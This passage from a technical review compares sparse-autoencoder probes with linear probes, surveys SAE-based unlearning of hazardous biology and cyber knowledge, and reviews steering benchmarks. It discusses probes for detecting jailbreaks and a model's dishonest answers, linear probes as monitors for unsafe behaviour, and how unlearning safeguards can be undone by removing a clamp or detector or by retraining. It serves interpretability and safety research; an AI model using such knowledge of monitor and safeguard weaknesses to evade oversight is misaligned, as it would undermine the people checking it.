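This is consistent with Matryoshka SAEs' small lead on SAEBench's probing score. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels suggested in a post about the paper that researchers could train SAEs directly for task performance, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse.

### Classifiers that read the whole text

Some earlier results favored SAEs. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, a method called max-pooling. This makes sense for latents because the maximum shows whether a concept came up at all. For comparison, they applied max-pooling to each entry of the raw activation, but a single entry has no particular meaning, so its maximum isn't very informative.

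Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better competitor. An attention probe learns a vector $q$ that decides how much weight each token gets and a vector $v$ that does the classifying:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}\; (x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. If one sentence in a long email gives it away as spam, the probe can give most of the weight to that sentence. This changed how often the SAE probes won:

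| SAE probe | Competitor | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last-token probes | 2.2% |
| max-pooled | last-token probes | 19.6% |
| whichever did better on validation data | best of last-token and attention probes | 8.7% |

The percentages come from few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives 2.2%. The three figures match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong ordinary method, and then the improvement disappeared.

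A similar question arises about *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), in which Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found that SAE classifiers did better than ordinary ones. They tested Gemma 2 models on detecting harmful prompts, toxic comments in several languages, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They added up each latent's values over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents.

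On toxic comments, this method reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the activation. In another experiment, latents from a two-billion-parameter model were nearly as good as a nine-billion-parameter model's own latents at predicting whether the larger model would answer a question correctly.

However, the SAE classifier used every token and the activation probe used only the last one. In comparisons of this kind, attention probes cut the SAEs' wins by more than half. The classifier also had at least 16,000 inputs, so its success isn't evidence that a few meaningful latents are enough. Across all of Gallifant and colleagues' transfers between languages, 10 to 50 selected latents had a higher mean F1 than the full set, though the full set had the best individual results.

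Stronger baselines may not account for the whole disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the 0-or-1 conversion made their SAE probes worse, but they applied it to each latent's maximum, not its sum. A latent with a value of 0.4 on each of five tokens has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.4, so it becomes 1 if the sum is converted and 0 if the maximum is. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a fair test would keep the model, data, labels and tuning effort the same and vary one choice at a time. Running attention probes on the tasks of Gallifant and colleagues would be a simple first step.

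### Harmful requests with unfamiliar disguises

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of SAE probes for detecting harmful requests to a chat model, a task that matters for AI safety. Some requests came with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary classifiers on familiar data but thought they might do better on unfamiliar data.

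The training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a test set for model safety, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and embedded prompts in innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The unfamiliar set used other sources of prompts, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 unfamiliar examples. The probes used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

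The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Around 20 latents classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap.

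The linear probe's score on this task was nearly perfect, so SAE probes could hardly have beaten it. Still, they did worse exactly where Smith and colleagues had expected them to have an advantage.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation instead of on selected latents. These are the losses in AUC compared with a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
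|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

These probes could use every latent, so choosing too few can't explain their losses. The reconstruction evidently lacked some information that the linear probe relied on, but this made little difference until the prompts changed.

### Why the linear probe won

Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

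- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The latents may represent misleading clues just as well as real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

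They think several of these are true at once. The reconstruction losses support the idea that something is missing. Complicated concepts can't be the only reason for the gap, because ordinary probes also beat the best SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial activations, where every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap is a real limitation of current SAEs and not a result of noisy tests on language models. However, those probes had two million labeled activations, and an ordinary probe should win with that much data.

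After their experiments, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The SAE also helped the linear probe in their comparison. While preparing the data, they noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such clues before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar clues without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens and looking at where it was most active.

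After these experiments, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and turned to other approaches. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough for this decision, which was also based on the 113-dataset study and other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behavior and recommended that future work focus on why SAEs fail instead of on small improvements in reconstruction. They were also impressed by linear probes, which they think can monitor models for unsafe behavior with little compute.

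### One latent against one entry of the activation

SAEs do well on SAEBench's k-sparse probing score, which seems to conflict with these results. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a fully trained SAE reached an accuracy of 0.72 with a single latent, while SAEBench's baseline, which uses a single entry of the raw activation, gets about 0.65.

A single activation entry is a weak baseline for an SAE latent. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation, the component in each entry is only 1/48 of the direction's length, so a probe on one entry barely detects the concept. A latent has its own direction across all the entries, and it detects the concept well if that direction is close to the concept's.

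A linear probe on the full activation and a probe on one SAE latent both use a single direction. The linear probe can learn any direction from the labels, but the one-latent probe must use one from the SAE's dictionary.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. SAE latents match labeled concepts better than single entries do, but worse than a direction fitted to the labels, so they usually aren't useful for this task.

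The choice of datasets also matters. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new SAE design beats existing SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but its lead is marginal on the 113 datasets used for the sae-probes score.

### Scarce examples in larger models

The comparisons of SAE probes with ordinary ones by Kantamneni, Gallifant, Smith and their colleagues all used models with at most nine billion parameters. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. They trained linear, attention and SAE probes, among others, to detect when Llama-3.3-70B gives a dishonest answer under pressure. The SAE probes used 1,024 latents. The researchers also tested spam detection on Gemma-2-9B and a series of Qwen models.

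Kantamneni and colleagues made data scarce by reducing both classes together. Tyagi and Heimersheim reduced only the positive examples, because someone looking for rare misbehavior usually has thousands of normal examples. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding all the available negative examples raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best kinds of probe. SAEs were supposed to help when data is scarce, but this gain doesn't require one. Larger models also tended to need fewer positive examples.

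Those averages mix several kinds of probe, so we can't tell from them whether SAE probes perform as well as linear ones in a model of that size. But the researchers saw the same effect of L0 on Gemma-2-9B as Kantamneni and colleagues. An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408 made better probes than one with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259. Both SAEs are far denser than the L0 range of 50 to 150 that SAEBench recommends as a compromise.

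## Unlearning: removing knowledge through selected latents

Unlearning changes a model's activations, rather than only reading them as a classifier does, so that the model can no longer use what it knows about one subject. The usual test comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 four-option questions. A good method lowers the model's accuracy on these questions toward the 25% that guessing would give, while preserving its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects.

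### Choosing latents and clamping them

Most unlearning methods retrain the model's weights, which makes it hard to tell whether they removed the knowledge or only hid it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, hoped that SAEs would make the process easier to inspect, because a researcher can read what each latent responds to before turning it off. They worked with the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and the older Gemma-2B. Their main procedure has four steps:

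1. Run the SAE on "forget" text about the hazardous subject and on "retain" text from Wikipedia, and record how often each latent is active on each.
2. Discard every latent that is active on more than a set share of the retain tokens, such as 1%.
3. Rank the remaining latents by how often they are active on the forget text and keep the top ones.
4. While the model runs, set each chosen latent to a fixed negative value $-c$ whenever it is above zero, and leave it alone otherwise.

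This last step is called clamping. If a latent has the value $h$ and the direction $d$, clamping changes the reconstruction by

$$\Delta \hat{x} = -(h + c)\,d$$

Setting a latent to zero changes the activation by $-h\,d$, where $h$ is the latent's value and $d$ is its decoder direction. If the value is 10, clamping it to −20 changes the activation three times as much as zeroing does, and leaves the latent contributing in the direction opposite to the concept.

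Gemma-2B answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly, some of them by luck. Farrell and colleagues therefore counted only the questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B. They filtered the MMLU questions in the same way.

The filter removes lucky guesses but keeps questions that can be answered without knowing the subject. In WMDP-bio, the longest option is correct 42% of the time. Gemma-2B also got 39 of the 172 questions right in every order of the options when it saw only the options. A method could therefore lower the score partly by disrupting the model's use of such cues.

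### One latent and one question

Farrell and colleagues first tried a single latent of Gemma-2B that responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. They picked a question on which it was active, about antibiotic resistance in bats, and lowered the clamp step by step. The results were:

| Value of the latent | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the correct option keeps a probability above 0.99 |
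| −5 | very little |
| −10 to −15 | the correct option starts to lose probability to a wrong one |
| about −20 | the wrong option has a probability above 0.99 |

Setting the latent to zero was not enough to remove the knowledge, although the latent had a clear meaning and was active mostly on the correct option. Clamping it to −20 hardly affected the model's predictions on ordinary web pages, and accuracy on the MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp was below −30.

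The model also became as certain of a wrong answer as it had been of the right one, instead of guessing. It was wrong in 19 of the 24 orderings of the options, and this number ranged from 2 to 24 for other latents and questions. Farrell and colleagues note that the model may have lost the old information or replaced it with something false, and they aren't sure which is better.

### Ten latents against RMU

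To remove more than one topic, they clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents in Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains weights in three layers to push the activations on forget text toward a random direction, while penalizing changes to those on retain text.

Clamping and RMU could lower WMDP-bio accuracy by similar amounts. At the same level of unlearning, clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but increased prediction loss on web pages less, so the two measures of side effects ranked the methods in opposite orders. Farrell and colleagues gave more weight to MMLU and concluded that SAEs, or the way researchers intervene with them, would have to improve a lot to compete with RMU. Giving MMLU more weight seems reasonable, because average prediction loss on web pages can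 rise only slightly even when a model has completely lost a few facts.

RMU also made Gemma-2B favor option A, which it chose on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. A model can therefore score low because it no longer processes the question properly.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether clamping worked in a similarly crude way, with the latents detecting the subject and any large push then disrupting the model. They kept the original latents as detectors but pushed along the direction of a randomly chosen latent instead. Unlearning became much worse in Gemma-2-2B, so the specific directions mattered there. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well.

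### A reply with a different scoring rule

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with two changes to the method. Clamp Prime acts only when a latent exceeds a small positive threshold, which should reduce false alarms. Refusal Clamp uses the selected latents only as detectors. When any of them exceeds the threshold, it sets a different latent, labeled as refusal-related, to a large negative value.

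They combined forgetting and side effects into one number. Let $R$ be the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$R = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{after}} - 0.25}{\text{acc}_{\text{before}} - 0.25}\right), \qquad \text{score} = R_{\text{MMLU}}\,(1 - R_{\text{WMDP}})$$

A score of 1 means that the model forgot everything on WMDP-bio and nothing on MMLU. These are the best settings they found for each method:

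| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.299 | 0.552 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.272 | 0.535 | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp scores 0.016 higher than RMU. It removes more of the targeted knowledge but loses 3.6 points on MMLU, while RMU loses none. Khoriaty and colleagues claim fewer side effects than RMU as one of their contributions, but this table shows the opposite. Refusal Clamp's lead depends on how the formula weighs forgetting against retained performance. RMU would win this comparison under a rule that rejects any setting with a noticeable loss on MMLU.

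The two studies also differ in most of their choices:

| | Farrell and colleagues | Khoriaty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Gemma-2-2B | chat | base |
| Layer of the SAE | 3 | 7 |
| Questions counted | those the model gets right in all 24 orders | all |
| Retain text for choosing latents | Wikipedia | harmless biology |
| Retain text for training RMU | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |

The retain text matters most. Khoriaty and colleagues chose latents that separate hazardous biology from harmless biology, but trained RMU to protect only Wikipedia text. RMU could therefore treat all biology as dangerous. They acknowledge that this may slightly inflate their method's score on subjects close to biology, such as human aging.

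The reply therefore shows that clamping can come close to RMU on a small model, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. A threshold above zero is a sensible change. It's less clear why Refusal Clamp works, since pushing a refusal latent to a negative value should make refusals less likely. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the modified model produced gibberish. So did the model modified with RMU, so both methods may work largely by disrupting the model.

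### Latents as a trigger for "I don't know"

More recent work uses latents only to detect the subject. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognize when a model is about to use unwanted knowledge. When the classifier triggers, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know", and otherwise the original model answers as usual. They tested the method, called ARIA, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions.

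| Model | Method | WMDP-cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| | RMU | 28.2% | 32.2% |
| | ARIA | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 32.2% | 35.9% |
| | RMU | 25.7% | 33.4% |
| | ARIA | 0.0% | 34.5% |

Before unlearning, the models scored only 7 or 8 points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and RMU removed most of it in Gemma. ARIA's score falls to zero because "I don't know" always counts as wrong, while a model that had lost the knowledge and guessed would still be right about a quarter of the time. ARIA's smaller loss on MMLU is better evidence in its favor than the drop to zero.

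On TOFU, a test with facts about invented authors, ARIA's answers overlapped least with the answers it was meant to forget. But it scored worst on a measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw those facts. One would expect this from a method that blocks answers without changing what the model knows.

Li, Duan and colleagues compared ARIA only with methods that change the weights. The comparison shows that blocking answers beats retraining on these tests, but not that the blocking needs an SAE. An ordinary probe on the activations could trigger the blocking instead, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes usually classify better than latents.

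The latents did help the researchers understand ARIA's errors. Several of its false alarms on harmless questions came from latents that respond to a style of answering. One of these latents responded to openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget data but are unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Retraining can restore knowledge that a model seemed to lose in unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this to neurons that learn to suppress knowledge during unlearning while the knowledge stays intact. Retraining on a small part of the forget data can then bring back facts that this part doesn't contain.

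*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) measured the effect by unlearning 10% of a dataset and then retraining the model on a tenth of that portion. It tracked how easily the model completed an answer when given a short beginning. Answers removed by RMU came back more sharply with ordinary weight updates than with updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole. So RMU, the baseline for clamping, doesn't reliably remove knowledge either. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered much of the knowledge after RMU by removing a single direction from the activations.

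Clamping leaves the knowledge in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can get all of it back by running the model without the clamp, so the method can protect only a model that users reach through a company's servers.

Li, Duan and colleagues tested ARIA against further fine-tuning, rewritten prompts and up to 64 attempts at each question. Accuracy on WMDP-cyber never rose above 0.25%. However, ARIA doesn't change the model's weights, so this result mainly shows that the detector kept triggering after fine-tuning. It provides little evidence about how well ARIA would resist an attacker who can remove the detector.

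### Small and erratic scores in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues turned the clamping procedure into one of SAEBench's eight scores. For each SAE, the evaluation tries 16 settings, which combine 10 or 20 latents, four clamp strengths and two limits on how often a latent may fire on retain text. It discards settings that reduce MMLU accuracy to 0.99 or lower, counting only questions the original model gets right in every order of the answer options. It then takes the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining settings. In published tables a higher score is better, apparently because the score is reported as one minus this accuracy. A score of 0.05 would then mean that the model still correctly answers 95% of the questions it knew.

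ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction of the seven designs but did about as well as the others on unlearning. Layer mattered more than design. In Gemma Scope, unlearning worked best in the earlier layers, and SAEs from the last layer tested scored close to zero at every dictionary size. Probing scores rose in later layers, so choosing a layer by its probing score would tend to give poor unlearning.

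The score also covers only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge to be worth testing on only one of the available unlearning test sets. Karvonen and colleagues recommend larger models or test sets that better match the knowledge of small models.

The scores published by Ghosh and colleagues in 2026 show how little most SAEs achieve. Of the 24 SAEs they trained on 500 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B, 19 scored below 0.1, and the median was about 0.04. These are the eight with about 65,000 latents and an L0 below 250:

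| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretability score | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 167 | 0.992 | 0.755 | 0.308 |
| ReLU | 220 | 0.987 | 0.798 | 0.188 |
| BatchTopK | 81 | 0.990 | 0.831 | 0.168 |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 0.990 | 0.813 | 0.133 |
| BatchTopK | 162 | 0.992 | 0.792 | 0.084 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 0.987 | 0.820 | 0.062 |
| Matryoshka | 160 | 0.992 | 0.817 | 0.051 |
| ReLU | 107 | 0.979 | 0.844 | 0.030 |

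Three of these SAEs have a loss recovered of 0.992, yet their unlearning scores are 0.308, 0.084 and 0.051. The SAE with the lowest interpretability score is the best at unlearning and the one with the highest is the worst, and the tau between interpretability and unlearning scores is −0.5. This is not enough to conclude that readable latents are bad for unlearning. Across all 24 SAEs the tau is about 0.27, because six very dense ReLU SAEs do badly on both scores, and without those six it is about −0.2.

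The unlearning scores are also too unstable for ranking designs. With 5, 25, 50 and 500 million training tokens, the JumpReLU SAE at the top of the table scored 0.043, 0.047, 0.099 and 0.308. The ReLU SAE at the bottom scored 0.154, 0.169, 0.137 and 0.030, while its reconstruction improved. Ghosh and colleagues call unlearning the evaluation most sensitive to configuration.

Part of the instability may come from the MMLU rule. Farrell and colleagues used 300 MMLU questions for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, so three wrong answers are enough to disqualify a setting, and the score then comes from a weaker clamp.

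### Why readable latents and good reconstruction don't help much

A detector only needs an accurate description of when a latent is active, but clamping also needs the latent's direction to affect the answer. The evolution latent in Gemma-2B was easy to describe and active on the right option, yet removing it changed nothing. It apparently marked the topic, while the model got the answer from elsewhere. Even the successful clamp at −20 doesn't show that the latent held the knowledge, since random directions worked as well in that model.

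Knowledge of a subject can also involve many latents. A model might answer a question about a virus using latents for the virus, a protein, an organ and a laboratory method, each of which may have an accurate description. Strongly altering a few of them can spoil the answer while leaving the others intact.

Side effects depend on where else a latent is active, even weakly. On ordinary web pages, the evolution latent activated on words about survival and advantages, reaching at most 2.6, compared with 10.9 on WMDP-bio. The basic clamp sets an activation to −20 whether it was 0.1 or 10. A latent that just meets the 1% limit on retain text would trigger the clamp about ten times in a text of 1,000 tokens. An interpretability score based on a handful of texts would rarely capture these activations.

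Reconstruction is even less related to the task, because it depends on the whole dictionary and mostly on text about other subjects, while unlearning uses 10 or 20 latents out of thousands. A new design can improve average reconstruction without improving any of the latents that matter for one subject, or it can split that subject among more latents. Selecting latents by their effect on the model's answers is more direct, and on Gemma-2B it produced slightly fewer side effects than selecting them by how often they are active. But Farrell and colleagues warn that this can overfit to the test questions.

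## Steering: interpretability scores against control of the output

Unlearning pushes latents down to take a subject out of a model's answers. Steering usually does the opposite and pushes a latent up to bring a concept in. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball in every answer can steer with a latent described as "baseball":

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m\, d$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction, $m$ is the highest value the latent reaches on ordinary text, and the steering factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. The description "baseball" comes from texts that activate the latent. Choosing a latent by its description assumes that a latent that responds to baseball also makes the model write about baseball.

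### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE had a latent for every concept in the test. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the answer fits the instruction ($I$) and whether the text is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

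$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The combined score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A model that repeats "baseball" fifty times therefore scores 0, even with a perfect concept rating. Five of the ten instructions were used to pick the best of 14 steering factors, and the other five were used to calculate the score.

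*AxBench* also measured detection, meaning how well each method recognizes texts that contain the concept. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
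| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept and puts it before the user's request. Difference-in-means needs labeled examples, 144 per concept in this test. Its direction is the average activation of the texts with the concept minus the average of those without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also learns a single direction from labeled examples, but trains it for detection and steering together.

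The lowest score above zero is 1, which takes three ratings of 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers steered with a latent scored zero. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but it scored more than three times as high, so using a single direction doesn't explain the latents' low scores.

### Why good detection doesn't bring good steering

Ranking the methods by detection and by steering gives the same order for only seven of the fifteen pairs. Choosing the SAE latent with labeled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made its steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE latent.

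Suppose an activation has two entries, $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise that affects both. The best probe has the weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise and leaves $c$. But the concept changes only the first entry, so its direction is $(1, 0)$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ would also push down the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

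In an SAE, the encoder detects concepts and the decoder contains the directions that steering adds. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, the interpretability score stayed the same, but steering with a shuffled "baseball" latent would push the model toward some other concept.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The judge rates steered answers against the latents' published descriptions, which often name a single word when the latent stands for something broader. If a latent's description is wrong, its steered answers get a concept rating of 0 even when the latent clearly affects the text.

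### Ninety SAEs ranked by both scores

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six L0 levels. All have about 16,000 latents and use a middle layer of their model. For each SAE, they drew 100 latents that already had descriptions and averaged two scores over them, the interpretability score from SAEBench and the steering score from *AxBench*.

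The overall tau of 0.298 is clearly above zero, because shuffled steering scores would produce a value so far from zero only about once in 5,000 tries. But the link varies a lot between groups of SAEs:

| Group | SAEs | Tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
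| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 |
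| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 |

Fifteen SAEs form 105 pairs, but each SAE belongs to 14 of them, so the pairs are far from independent and the intervals are wide. The negative values for Gated SAEs and for an L0 of 520 are compatible with no relation at all. (In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the subgroup intervals have another meaning. They show the range to expect if the two scores were unrelated, so the one for an L0 of 50 runs from −0.37 to 0.37 and doesn't contain the estimate of 0.54.)

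The decline with L0 is more credible than any single value. The difference between 0.54 and −0.22 is almost three times its standard error if we treat the two groups as independent, although they are the most extreme of the six. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the scores agree best for sparse SAEs seems reasonable.

Sparsity may also account for part of the overall link. SAEBench found that interpretability scores are best at a low L0, so if sparse SAEs also steer better, interpretability and steering scores will correlate across SAEs with different L0s even if they are unrelated at any given L0. The average tau over the six L0 levels is only 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Other factors still influence this figure, because the 15 SAEs at each level come from three language models and five designs.

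### Latents that respond to a word and latents that produce it

One explanation for the weak link is that many latents track what the model reads and have little influence on what it writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They began with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The 20 words with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote. If $T$ is the set of words on which the latent is most active and $\ell$ is this list of 20, then

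$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

is the input score. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral beginning "In my experience," and amplified the latent strongly. They then took the word from the list that ranked highest among the model's predictions:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

where $p$ is that word's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The fraction is tiny for any likely word, so the output score is roughly the increase in the word's probability.

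Two latents of Gemma-2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength didn't bring its concept into the model's continuations of "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other latent, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

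Arad and colleagues found that few of the latents they sampled have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while latents in between tend to score low on both. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, where few latents should have much direct influence on the next word. The link between interpretability and steering might differ in later layers.

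The input score is not an interpretability score. A judge model might accurately describe the "hair" latent if, for example, the latent is active just before words about appearance. The study therefore explains how an interpretable latent can fail at steering, but it doesn't measure how often latents with high interpretability scores have low output scores.

A high output score doesn't make a latent faithful either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 example from Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by editing its activations along one direction. One part of that direction tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other part could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit worked through a route the model doesn't use on its own.

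### Selecting latents by their output score

Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents above a minimum output score:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues got for the same layers. But their own unfiltered latents already scored much higher than Wu's, perhaps because they sampled other instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. Compared with that higher baseline, the filter improved steering by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

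With the strictest filter, the latents beat ReFT-r1 in layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) and came close to it in layer 20 (0.546 against 0.630). But the filtered averages cover only the concepts whose latents pass, while the ReFT-r1 averages cover all the concepts. In an earlier experiment across all layers, a minimum of 0.01 already excluded about 60% of the latents. Filtering is useful for finding out which concepts an SAE can steer, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular concept whose latent has been dropped.

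### Δ Token Confidence and the 52.52% improvement

Wang and colleagues proposed another way to select latents, which they call Δ Token Confidence. It starts from the probabilities $p_j$ that the model gives to the next word:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p^{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p^{\text{original}})$$

Despite the name, a lower $C_k$ means a more confident model. The main experiments use $k = 1$, so only the most likely word counts. If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $\Delta C_1$ is −0.59, and if it lowers the top probability to 0.1, $\Delta C_1$ is 1.61. The selector ranks an SAE's latents by the size of the change in either direction, divides them into tiers, tests how well the tiers steer and keeps the best one. The measure doesn't take a latent's meaning into account.

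| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

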